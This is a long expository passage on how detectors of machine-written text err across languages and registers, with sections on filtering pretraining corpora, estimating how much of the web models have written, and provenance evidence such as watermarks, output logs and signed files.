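A change of language is a harder test. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (October 2026) covers four English-trained detectors besides the one that flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh. One of the four flagged 79.6% of student essays and reports, while another flagged no texts, human or machine. When the author, Mansur Ozaman, reset their thresholds on Kazakh writing for a false-positive rate of 1%, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine text. A better threshold therefore can't fix the problem, which is how the detectors rank the texts.

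Ozaman also trained detectors on Kazakh, pairing human passages with machine texts on the same topics and in the same register. One had an AUROC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human passages as machine-written, and 24.4% when he cut them to their first 50 words. He had asked the models for 150 to 250 words, but they often wrote less. Only 0.5% of human passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 18.5% of machine texts, so the detector learned to treat short length as a sign of machine writing. In a later version, shortening some of the human training passages to match lowered the false-positive rate on 50-word excerpts from 26.9% to 13.2%.

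The human passages were also excerpts from published pages, while the models wrote complete pieces. A digit appeared in 86% of the human passages and 28% of the machine ones. A simple classifier that used only 23 surface measures, such as the spread of sentence lengths and the rate of punctuation, reached an AUROC of 0.979. Ozaman concludes that part of the separation reflects genre and form rather than authorship. As his attempt shows, a prompt that names the topic, register and length doesn't guarantee a text that matches in all three.

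The detector caught at least 96.8% of the texts from each global model, but only 47.1% and 62.7% of those from two models adapted to Kazakh. The false-positive rates are approximate because the human data is flawed. Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of 52 sampled human passages valid, and some of the others read like machine translation.

### New models and changing human writing

A detector can also miss text from a new model in a register where it detects older models well. Ren and colleagues tested Pangram on scientific abstracts by GPT-5.4 when OpenAI released the model in March 2026. Pangram flagged 34% as machine-written or machine-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on abstracts by older models. At the time of the release, Pangram's developer had reported that it caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues can't explain the discrepancy, but suggest that their prompts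 or the length of the texts may have differed from Pangram's training data. Pangram's performance on the abstracts improved greatly after an update in May.

Developers can update a detector for a new model by generating more machine-written counterparts with it. They can't update it the same way when human writing changes, because text from after 2022 may not be human. Ren and colleagues estimated the effect of such changes by training a classifier on abstracts from 2010 and machine rewrites of them, then applying it to later abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. It wrongly flagged 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 and 26.6% from 2020. Scientists had changed how they write abstracts, and part of that change made the classifier more likely to label their sentences as machine-written.

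A small classifier trained on one year's abstracts is much more fragile than a commercial detector. Ren and colleagues also estimated how much of the text in abstracts from 2023 and 2025 was machine-written. Their own classifiers, trained on abstracts from 2020, found an increase more than three times as large as the one found by a method that adapts to unlabelled current text. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive method's, so its larger and more varied training data seem to have protected it from a similar overestimate so far.

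## Filtering model-written text out of pretraining corpora

A language model learns from a *pretraining corpus*, billions or trillions of words taken mostly from the web. Developers who want to keep model-written pages out of it can run a detector and delete the pages it flags. Hardly anyone notices when a filter wrongly deletes a web page, so these errors are less likely to be challenged than a false accusation against a student. If the detector measures register instead of authorship, the corpus loses particular kinds of human writing and the next model learns less from them.

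### The dispute over model collapse

The usual reason for filtering is to prevent *model collapse*, the loss of accuracy and variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) induced it in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of those articles, fine-tuned a fresh copy on the continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. Perplexity on human-written Wikipedia text rose from 29 to 59. With SmolLM2, a newer small model, the same process raised perplexity only from 13.4 to 14.8, but it reached 90 when SmolLM2 always chose the most probable next word.

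That experiment replaced all the human text with machine text, which no developer would do on purpose. Researchers disagree about what happens when a corpus contains both. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites one proof that as little as 0.1% machine text can stop a model from improving further, and another that developers can limit the drift by adding machine text to the original human text instead of replacing it. The proofs are compatible, since extra data may stop helping even if the model never gets much worse.

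*Position* (2025), which disputes how researchers use the term "collapse", calculates how long total collapse takes in a very simple case. A "model" here is a list of probabilities for *N* possible outcomes, and each new model learns its list from *D* samples of the previous model's output. Eventually one outcome has all the probability. If all the outcomes start out equally likely, this takes about *D* log *N* generations, or about 7 million for a million samples and a thousand outcomes. On this calculation, total collapse is hardly a present threat, though rare outcomes can disappear much sooner.

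Experiments on pretraining itself are more relevant to developers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training on machine text and found no deterioration at foreseeable scales in models trained on a mix of natural and machine-rephrased text, but textbook-style machine text produced the pattern that collapse theory predicts. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds in theory that a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as the data can be traced back to stable sources.

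These results suggest that the kind of machine text matters as well as the amount, so a detector that reports only origin gives developers part of the information they need. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* raises another concern besides collapse. As machine text takes up more of the web, future models may write less like people and more like earlier models.

### Quality filters that favour predictable text

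Developers were filtering web text for quality before chatbots, and one of their measures was perplexity. In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) processed a snapshot of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in pretraining corpora. For each of 48 languages, they trained a simple language model on Wikipedia and used it to score that language's pages by perplexity. Low perplexity meant that a page resembled Wikipedia. They then split each language's pages by score into three equal parts, the "head", "middle" and "tail".

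Journalism tended to land in the head. The tail contained lists of keywords, but also valid text whose vocabulary was unlike Wikipedia's, such as chatty blog comments and posts on specialised forums. On a standard test of word analogies, word representations that Wenzek and colleagues trained on the English head scored 77.9, compared with 62.0 for the tail. Perplexity was therefore a reasonable guide to quality, but it also measured register. Wenzek and colleagues deleted nothing on the basis of the score because they thought some of the tail might be useful. Perplexity filtering nevertheless became a basic tool for building corpora, according to Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*

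A detector that relies on raw perplexity deletes the most predictable pages, which a quality filter based on perplexity would keep. For example, the filter might keep pages with a perplexity below 60, while the detector deletes those below 20. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Page | Perplexity | Quality filter | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of search keywords | 400 | Deletes | Keeps |
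| Blog comments | 90 | Deletes | Keeps |
| Newspaper report | 35 | Keeps | Keeps |
| Volunteer's encyclopedia article | 15 | Keeps | Deletes |
| Chatbot's explanation | 12 | Keeps | Deletes |

Only the newspaper report passes both filters. The blog comments and the encyclopedia article are also human writing, but the quality filter removes the comments because they are too unpredictable, and the detector removes the article because it is too predictable.

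The conflict between quality filtering and detection is less severe in practice. CCNet's scoring model is much simpler than the ones detectors use, so the two can rank the same page differently. Binoculars also corrects for context, so it doesn't flag text just for having low perplexity. But chatbots write somewhat like encyclopedia editors by default, and filters that select for resemblance to Wikipedia favour that style.

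Many developers now use trained classifiers to judge text quality. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, a popular public corpus, rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5 and was trained on a language model's ratings. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5, an open chat model, rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the scores from two similar classifiers rose by about 0.4. With a cut-off of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, passed only after rewriting. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

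The rewritten pages were both Wikipedia-like and machine-written, so the experiment doesn't show which property raised the scores. Rewrites by human editors would have helped separate the two. For someone building a corpus, the result is much the same either way, because having a chatbot rewrite a page can get it into the corpus.

Another widely used quality classifier, DCLM, comes even closer to being a detector in reverse, because much of the text it was trained to prefer was machine-written. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, DCLM's developers trained it to prefer machine-generated instructions and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations over general web text.

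Changing the order of filtering doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a quality filter runs before the detector and keeps half the machine-written pages and a third of the human ones. A corpus that was a quarter machine-written then becomes a third machine-written. These rates are invented, but any filter that keeps machine-written pages at a higher rate than human ones will raise the machine-written share. The detector then has a larger share of pages to remove, and the human pages that remain are the ones most like machine text.

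Some machine text can get past both kinds of filter. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages produced by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense generated by a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the few before it. It found one such page among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, the parent corpus of FineWeb-Edu. The page included the phrase "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A perplexity-based detector would probably pass it as well, since nonsense has high surprisal. A reproduction of the FineWeb pipeline kept only 3.0% of the archived maze pages.

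### How much of the web models have written

A developer deciding whether to filter needs to know how much machine text there is and where. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates this from 5.1 million pages in 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken from January 2019 to August 2026. Among pages with at least 500 characters of text, the researchers estimate that about 24% contained text that a model had written or edited by August 2026. The estimated share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

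Machine text is distributed unevenly. Its estimated share is 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It is 11.6% for the sites that other important sites link to most and 27.5% for the least connected group, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

Other published estimates range from 10% to nearly half, mainly because they count different things. The marketing firm Graphite reported that nearly half the English-language articles in a Common Crawl sample were mostly machine-written. Dolezal and colleagues put machine-written or machine-assisted text at about 35% of new English pages by mid-2025. Newly published pages should contain more machine text than the web as a whole, which still holds decades of older writing. The Pew Research Center's 10% is the share of pages that one detector flagged, uncorrected for errors, and it includes pages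 with little text. According to the paper that reported 24%, its own detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if those pages were included, which is closer to Pew's result.

The 24% figure combines the output of two detectors. An open version of Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars scored only pages containing English. The researchers set both thresholds to flag 1% of human text in a benchmark, then measured false-positive rates on pages that Common Crawl had captured before 2022, when almost no web text was machine-written. On the English-only pages, the open Pangram model flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%, so the benchmark thresholds didn't transfer to human text on the web.

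The errors also varied by type of site. The table gives false-positive rates on older English-only pages and the estimated share of pages in all languages that contained machine text in August 2026.

| Web address | Open Pangram, false positives | Binoculars, false positives | Estimated share with machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% | 29.5% |
| .net | 3.8% | 3.9% | 20.4% |
| .org | 4.1% | 2.7% | 14.6% |
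| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% | 5.8% |

Binoculars made more mistakes on university and government pages than on commercial ones, as one would expect if formal, formulaic writing caused errors. But web addresses are only a rough guide to register, since a university site can host both a research paper and a student's blog. Page length may also contribute to the difference if institutional pages tend to be short, because Binoculars wrongly flagged 6.9% of pages under 900 characters and 1.3% of those over 1,800. The open Pangram model had the opposite pattern, with its highest error rate, 5.9%, on the longest pages.

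The open Pangram model's false positives also clustered within sites, which the researchers think may be due to site templates. A template is neither register nor origin, and such errors would be especially damaging to a corpus because they could remove much of a site at once. The model did worst on pages that combine English with another language, flagging 28.5% of them, while Binoculars flagged 2.8%.

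Binoculars and the open Pangram model made almost independent mistakes on older human pages. They both flagged 5,278 of 1.77 million pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. A filter that deleted only pages flagged by both would have a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. But in the most recent crawls, Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that the Pangram model flagged, so the filter would miss most of the machine text that the Pangram model detects.

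To estimate prevalence from detector flags, the researchers built a statistical model that accounts for both false positives and missed machine text. It estimates false-positive rates separately by language, length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links, and it takes detection rates from benchmarks. The overall estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in nearly all the variations they tried, but rose to 27.7% when they assumed that the detectors' error rates hadn't changed since 2021. In a small pilot that let the false-positive rate drift gradually, the estimate could be anywhere from 9% to 22%, because a rise in flags could mean either more machine text or more false alarms. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much human web writing has changed since 2021, and the reported interval of 22.9% to 24.4% doesn't include this uncertainty.

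### The same filter on commercial and legal pages

When machine-written text is rare and a detector's false-positive rate is high, filtering can delete more human text than machine text. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus has 600,000 commercial pages, 30% of them machine-written, and 100,000 legal pages, 5% of them machine-written. A detector catches 90% of the machine text in both groups. It wrongly flags 1% of human commercial pages and 10% of human legal pages, perhaps because legal wording is often formulaic. The developer deletes everything the detector flags.

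| | Commercial | Legal | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 600,000 | 100,000 | 700,000 |
| Machine-written pages | 180,000 | 5,000 | 185,000 |
| Machine-written pages deleted | 162,000 | 4,500 | 166,500 |
| Human pages deleted | 4,200 | 9,500 | 13,700 |
| Human share of deleted pages | 2.5% | 68% | 7.6% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 10% | 2.7% |

The filter removed more than twice as many human-written legal pages as human-written commercial pages, even though there were only a sixth as many of the legal pages to begin with. People wrote 68% of the legal pages it deleted. The pooled figures look tolerable despite this, with a false-positive rate of 2.7% and more than nine in ten deleted pages machine-written.

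Both the detector's error rate and the scarcity of machine text among the legal pages contribute to this. If the detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human-written legal pages, it would delete 950 of them along with the 4,500 machine-written ones, and 17% of the deleted legal pages would still be human-written.

A false-positive rate of 10% on legal text may be too pessimistic, given how well Binoculars did on real contract provisions. The figures for web addresses allow a rough check with less extreme rates. If Binoculars caught 72.7% of machine text on the web, as it did in the RAID benchmark, 9% of the .com pages it flagged would be human-written, compared with 51% of both the .edu and the .gov pages. The open Pangram model would do better on .edu pages, with 32%. These calculations apply English error rates to pages in all languages, and the human-written shares would be larger if the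 detectors caught less machine text than in the benchmark. Even so, a false-positive rate below 5% can make half of a filter's deletions wrong.

### Estimating the share of machine-written legal pages

A developer might want to know how much legal text is machine-written before deciding whether to filter it. The share of pages flagged is a poor answer because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the flagged share *F* is

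$$F = pc + (1-p)f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{F - f}{c - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, the detector flags 14,000 of the 100,000 legal pages, or 14%. With the legal false-positive rate, the estimate is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%, which is the true share. With the pooled rate of 2.7%, it is (0.14 − 0.027) / (0.90 − 0.027), or about 13%. The developer would conclude that legal text was two and a half times as contaminated as it was, and might filter it more aggressively.

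The pooled rate gives the correct figure for the whole corpus, 26.4%, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake. Its figure for the commercial pages is also nearly correct, at 28.7% instead of 30%. The error is concentrated in the group that is small, mostly human-written and most prone to false alarms.

The false-positive rate for legal text also has to be accurate. If the developer measured it as 12% instead of 10%, the estimated share of machine-written pages would fall from 5% to 2.6%. The estimate is this sensitive because, when prevalence is low, most flags are false alarms, and the estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers. Even a correct estimate doesn't identify which pages are machine-written, so it can help a developer decide that a filter isn't worth applying to legal text, but it can't make the filter more accurate.

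Whether to apply the filter depends on how harmful machine text is. The example filter deletes about two human legal pages for every machine-written one, but only one human commercial page for every 39 machine-written ones. Filtering the legal pages makes sense only if a machine-written page does more harm than two human pages do good. The experiments with rephrased text make that hard to believe when 95% of the legal pages are human-written. Filtering the commercial pages is much easier to justify.

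### Thresholds for each register

The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of page. If the developer raised the threshold for legal pages until the false-positive rate fell to 1%, the catch rate might drop from 90% to 60%. The filter would then delete 950 human-written and 3,000 machine-written legal pages. The share of deletions that were mistakes would fall from two-thirds to about a quarter, and 2% of the remaining legal pages would be machine-written.

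*NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) describes a detector built on this principle for websites that sort posts into sections, such as reviews and recipes. The detector cleans up each post's text, calculates its Binoculars score and seven related measures, and compares each measure with the average for the post's section. A small classifier for each section combines the results, and its output adjusts the Binoculars score. The whole site uses a single threshold, set on human texts only.

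Cui and colleagues also required a low false-positive rate in every section. After setting the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they calculated an upper confidence bound on the rate in each section and rejected any detector whose bound exceeded 1% in any of them. This changes which detector looks best. A classifier based on DeBERTa caught 82.8% of machine texts, many of them altered to evade detection, while their own detector caught 55.5% and Binoculars with the same clean-up caught 50.5%. DeBERTa misclassified 7 of 7,521 human texts, no more than Binoculars, but was rejected because too many of those errors fell in one section.

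The check used only 521 human reviews, however, so a second wrong flag is enough to fail a detector. A developer with millions of older web pages could measure each register's error rate far more precisely. Keeping error rates this low also lets more machine text through. The best detector that passed the check missed nearly half of the machine text.

Posts on a website can be sorted by section, but Common Crawl doesn't label its pages by register. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a web corpus in which a classifier assigned pages to 25 registers in 9 main groups. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrong labels, was 66% on languages missing from its training data, so its labels would be less reliable there.

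None of the nine main groups covers legal writing, so thresholds based on them would probably pool contracts with other informational pages. One group, machine translation, is defined by how the text was produced, so even this register scheme partly sorts text by origin.

Some evidence suggests that losing a register would affect the resulting model. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on up to 100 billion tokens each, with text from one register per model. A model trained on the unfiltered mixture did better on average than any of the single-register models. The model trained on instructions was good at physical reasoning but barely better than guessing on questions about world knowledge, while narrative text helped with social situations. Training on news worked surprisingly badly, and training on opinion pieces such as reviews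 worked surprisingly well.

Combining instructions, descriptions and opinion improved results considerably, so a register filter can help if the developer chooses it deliberately. A detector with uneven error rates also changes the mixture, but unintentionally and usually by much less than in the experiments Myntti and colleagues ran. In the earlier example, legal pages fall from 18.4% of the human text to 17.1%, and an experiment that trains on a single register can't show whether a shift of that size matters. Myntti and colleagues also note that their benchmarks favor some registers over others. For example, none measures the ability to write poetry.

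### Error rates from older pages

Thresholds for each register require human text in every register. Pages from before 2022 are well suited to this because they come from the same web as the pages to be filtered, with the same menus, templates and badly extracted text. Benchmark essays lack these features, which may partly explain why a 1% threshold produced error rates of 3% to 4.5% on the web. A developer could run the HPLT classifier over the older crawls and measure a detector's false-positive rate for each register. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* has already done something similar for language, length and type of web address.

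Measuring a detector's false-positive rate on pre-2022 pages works only as long as people write much as they did then. Ren and colleagues' abstracts showed that scientific writing can change enough within a decade to raise a classifier's false-positive rate. The scoring models in perplexity-based detectors may also have memorised the older pages, which would make the measured error rate too high. A developer could avoid this by using a model whose training data ended before those pages were written.

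Calibration is hardest in languages with little text online. More than half of the non-English pages in the 5.1 million came from languages that none of the researchers' validation sets covered, so the researchers had to use a single threshold for all of them. The open Pangram model caught only 36% of machine text in the other languages the researchers could test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of model collapse for communities with little data, warns that detection systems may be biased against uncommon uses of language. A filter could then remove authentic but rare writing and leave machine text behind, and human pages are harder to replace in these languages.

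### Sampling suspicious pages less often

A developer doesn't have to choose between keeping a page and deleting it. Drayson and colleagues used a detector to decide how often each text should appear in the training data. If the detector gives text *i* a probability *q* of being machine-written, the text's weight is

$$w_i = \frac{(1 - q_i)^b}{\sum_j (1 - q_j)^b}$$

where *b* is at least 1 and larger values penalise suspicious texts more heavily. They drew one and a half times as many texts as they started with, allowing repeats but using no text more than ten times.

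Drayson and colleagues tested weighting on the same repeated cycle of training and generation as before, now with human text mixed in. Models trained on the whole mixture without weights deteriorated, while the weighted models did not. Weighting lowered the final models' perplexity on human text in all twelve comparisons, by 1.5% to 7.4% in eleven of them and by 25.7% in the other. When half of the mixture was human, weighting also beat a perfect detector that removed all the machine text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen machine text is useful, but the weighted models also trained on more examples, which may account for some of the advantage.

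This is direct evidence that filtering training data with a detector can improve the resulting models, but it doesn't settle what would happen with web data. The models were small, with 117 and 360 million parameters, and Drayson and colleagues continued training existing models instead of pretraining new ones. More importantly, the human texts were Wikipedia passages and the machine texts were continuations of the same passages. Register was therefore almost constant, so a detector that favoured one register would probably have done little damage.

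On a mixed corpus, weighting would reduce the effect of the detector's errors without correcting them. Suppose a detector gives a solicitor's lease a 0.9 probability of being machine-written and a blogger's post 0.1. With *b* equal to 1, the lease is 1/9 as likely to be drawn as the post, and with *b* equal to 2, it is 1/81 as likely. Humans wrote both, so the lease is still penalized for its register. Weighting is better than deletion when the probabilities accurately reflect the detector's uncertainty, which requires calibrating the detector separately for each register.

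### Filtering by crawl date

The simplest remedy is to keep every page that Common Crawl captured before 2022 without running a detector on it. These pages are almost certainly human-written, and skipping detection avoids every false positive among them. Restricting the whole corpus to these pages would go too far, because the resulting model would not learn about recent events or writing conventions adopted since then.

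A developer could instead run the detector only on pages that first appear in later crawls, and require stronger evidence in registers where it often errs. However, the crawl date gives only the latest time a page could have been written. A government notice first captured in 2026 might date from 2010, and a commercial page at an old address might have new text. Searching earlier crawls for the same text would identify some of the older text, but only if an earlier crawl had captured it.

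## Tracing provenance when the text alone cannot settle it

A date can also settle a dispute about a single text. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own book about how AI works, and one detector classified a passage as machine-generated with 98.7% confidence. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) dates the book to 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, so anyone who knows the date can dismiss the score.

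The same report describes the ghostwriter Sally McGraw, who had no such date as evidence. She sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detection tools had flagged it. McGraw has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years and says she wrote the whole sample herself. The client hired someone else. McGraw believes the detector results were the reason, but the client told NPR they weren't the deciding factor.

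### Three claims about one writing sample

The client could have used the scores to argue that the sample resembled machine text, that a model had produced it, or that McGraw had not written it.

Resemblance is the easiest to show, by comparing the text with recent human and machine writing of the same kind. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, including frequent em dashes, ideas in groups of three and sentences that open with "notably". A trained writer may use all of these. McGraw learned the em dash in journalism school, so her sample could easily resemble machine text even if she wrote every word.

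To show that a model produced the sample, the client would also need to know how rarely people write that way in that situation, and how common machine text is among the samples she receives. A detector's percentage gives her neither figure. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model score, a percentile within some reference collection, or the share of sentences that looked machine-like. Shane's 98.7% was clearly not a sound estimate of the chance that a model wrote her book.

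The claim that McGraw did not write the sample needs evidence about McGraw, such as drafts, notes or her ability to explain and extend the work. Evidence about whether a machine was involved can't replace it, because a ghostwriter could have written the sample without one.

Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings, but says "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." Rejecting without accusing protects a writer's reputation but not her income, since McGraw would have lost the same job either way. She now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. These changes may lower her detector scores without changing who writes her sentences.

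### Watermarks need a choice of words

Some evidence of machine origin doesn't depend on how a text reads. A *statistical watermark* is a hidden pattern in a model's word choices that the provider can check for. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the version the company uses for its Claude models. At many points, several next words would work equally well, and a random number normally decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine that number. The choices still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the words match it.

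Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. According to the Australian publication Information Age, Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID. The method chooses words by a kind of tournament, and a simplified version with one round works like this:

1. The key and the preceding words assign each candidate word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin.
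2. The program draws two candidates according to the model's probabilities.
3. It keeps the candidate with the 1. If both have the same number, it picks either at random.

Averaged over all possible keys, this procedure selects each word exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. To check a passage, someone with the key counts the 1s. Ordinary text has about as many 1s as 0s. In marked text, the expected share of 1s at each point is

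$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\right)$$

where *p* with the subscript *v* is the model's probability for word *v*. The sum is the chance that both draws produce the same word, in which case the tournament has nothing to choose between. If one word is certain, the sum is 1 and the expected share is one half, the same as in unmarked text. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton that has reached the word "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has nothing to act on.

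Suppose a chatbot explains a landlord's duties and drafts a lease. At each point in the explanation, four words are equally likely. At each point in the lease, a stock word has a probability of 0.9 and ten alternatives have a probability of 0.01 each. The checker examines 200 words of each text and reports a watermark if it counts at least 117 ones, which happens with unmarked text about 1% of the time. All the probabilities are invented.

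| | Explanation | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both draws agree | 25% | 81% |
| Expected share of 1s | 69% | 55% |
| Expected number of 1s in 200 words | 137.5 | 109.5 |
| Chance of finding the watermark | over 99% | 16% |

The real method needs less text because it runs many rounds for each word, but extra rounds can't mark a word that has no alternatives. Anthropic accepts that its watermark is sparser in factual passages and in most code.

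Register therefore affects watermarks too, but mainly by causing checkers to miss watermarked text. The solicitor who drafted a lease in 2015 didn't have the key, so about half of her words will score 1, however predictable they are. The false-positive rate depends on the threshold and can be the same for leases and diaries. But a lease repeats its phrases, and each repetition produces the same numbers, so a checker should count each phrase once. Otherwise it would wrongly flag leases more often.

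In practice even ordinary passages need to be fairly long. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that, according to OpenAI, its detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. That figure is an average, and the calculation above suggests it would be lower for contracts and higher for stories. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

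### Searching a provider's log

A provider that logs its models' outputs can search the log for a disputed passage. Logging doesn't alter the model's word choices, so the search can work even where a watermark would be weak. A match also shows when the model produced the words, and the stored request may show what the user wanted.

Register still matters when a text is checked against a log of model outputs, because predictable wording is more likely to match by coincidence. Suppose a lease contains a ten-word clause in which each word had a probability of one half. A model asked for such a clause has a 1 in 1,024 chance of writing exactly that one. If the log contains a million such requests, about a thousand of the answers will include the clause, and a solicitor who wrote it independently will match them all. Ten words with a probability of one eighth each have a chance of about 1 in a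 billion, so a coincidental match would be very unlikely. The solicitor's text would need a 30-word match to be equally strong evidence, because the strength of the evidence depends on the total surprisal of the matching words, which is 30 bits in both cases.

A log also contains people's own writing. If McGraw had asked a chatbot to correct her commas, its answer would contain her whole sample, and a search would find a nearly perfect match. Only the stored request would show that she had supplied the text. Finding no match is also weak evidence that a person wrote the text, because each provider can search only its own log, and people can run open models on their own computers without any provider keeping a record.

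Searching logs also requires providers to store people's conversations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists logging as one possible way to make AI output identifiable, but adds that providers should not process information about a text's creator for this purpose and should delete any other personal data once it is no longer needed for detection. A log that followed this advice could help establish that a model produced a passage, but not who asked for it.

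### Signed files and records of the work

Providers can also attach a signed statement to a file saying where it came from. The main standard is Content Credentials, from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that creates the file adds the statement, and a cryptographic signature lets anyone check who issued the statement and whether someone has changed it since. Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete.

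OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) compares this metadata with image watermarks. Metadata can carry more information, but uploads, format changes and screenshots can destroy it, whereas a watermark often survives them. Text loses its metadata even more easily, because copying a paragraph into an email leaves the metadata behind in the file. A client who received McGraw's sample that way would have no signature to check.

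The wording of a text has no effect on its signature, but register still matters because texts in different registers are shared in different ways. Solicitors exchange leases as finished files, so a signed record could travel with a lease from the drafter to the tenant. People type or paste forum posts and chat messages into a box on a website, so signed files would be of little use for these.

For the claim about a particular person, the best evidence usually comes from records of the work. Schnell's list includes draft histories, notes made at the time, records of sources and supervised writing. McGraw's strongest defence would be a document history showing that the sample grew and changed over several days. Such records can be manipulated, since someone could slowly retype a chatbot's answer, and their meaning depends on the kind of text. Solicitors often start a lease by pasting in an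 old one, so the edit history of an honestly written lease may show twenty pages appearing at once, as it would if someone had pasted in a chatbot's draft. Whoever judges the history needs to know how people normally produce that kind of document.

Asking the writer questions is another way to get new evidence. An instructor can ask why a student chose an example, change an assumption to see whether the argument survives, and choose each question in light of the last answer. Schnell argues that, in principle, the best test that adapts in this way is at least as informative as any fixed list of questions. But some people interview badly because of nerves or limited fluency, and a student who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may do well. The interview tests understanding, which may be what the instructor cares about most. McGraw's client cared about whether she could write, and could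 have asked her to write another page under supervision.

### When a person and a model both write

Records and questioning can show that a text had more than one writer. Labeling such a text "human" or "AI" then requires choosing a rule. If a person rewrites every sentence of a machine draft, the text is "AI" under a rule based on who produced the first draft and "human" under a rule based on who chose most of the words. Both rules are reasonable, but a detector trained on labels from one will appear to make errors when judged by the other.

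NPR's report includes a comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers, published in June 2026. A quarter of the papers combined human and machine text, and another quarter were written by a machine and then rewritten by a person. Pangram, the most consistently accurate detector, identified AI use in 37 of 40 papers in each of these groups. This is strong evidence that a detector can often tell when a model was involved, but it gave both groups the same result even though people had done different work in each.

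A watermark is easier to detect when the model chose more of the words. Suppose a person writes 200 words and asks a chatbot to polish them. The chatbot changes 20 words, each time choosing among four equally likely options, and copies the other 180, which carry no mark because copying involves no choice. The expected number of 1s is about 104, and the checker in the earlier example would find the watermark only about 3% of the time. If the chatbot changed half of the words, the checker would find it about 63% of the time. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

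When a person edits a model's draft, the watermark weakens. In OpenAI's figures, the detection rate fell to 17% after changes to a quarter of the words.

The share of words can also be a misleading measure of who did the work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that checkers may find a mark even where Claude only proofread, formatted or translated a person's text. Proofreading is unlikely to leave a detectable mark unless the text is long or the edits are heavy, but translation normally does, because Claude chooses every word. If a novelist spends five years writing a book and has Claude translate it, the whole translation will be watermarked.

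Ghostwriting complicated authorship before chatbots existed. When McGraw ghostwrites a book, the named author may not have written any of its sentences, even though no model was involved. Schnell ties scholarly authorship to accountability for the claims, the sources and the decision to publish, so he considers himself the only author of his partly machine-drafted paper. On this view, who chose the words and who answers for them are separate questions, and a detector or watermark checker could find evidence only about the first.

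### What the law requires of text

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the systems' output, including text, in a form that software can read, and to make it detectable as machine-generated. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

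The Commission's non-binding guidelines describe the scope of this duty. Text that mixes human and machine writing counts as machine-generated if the model did more than standard editing. The duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions or messages that only other machines will process. It also excludes grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation, but it covers summaries and substantial rewriting. The table compares these rules with what Anthropic says about its watermark.

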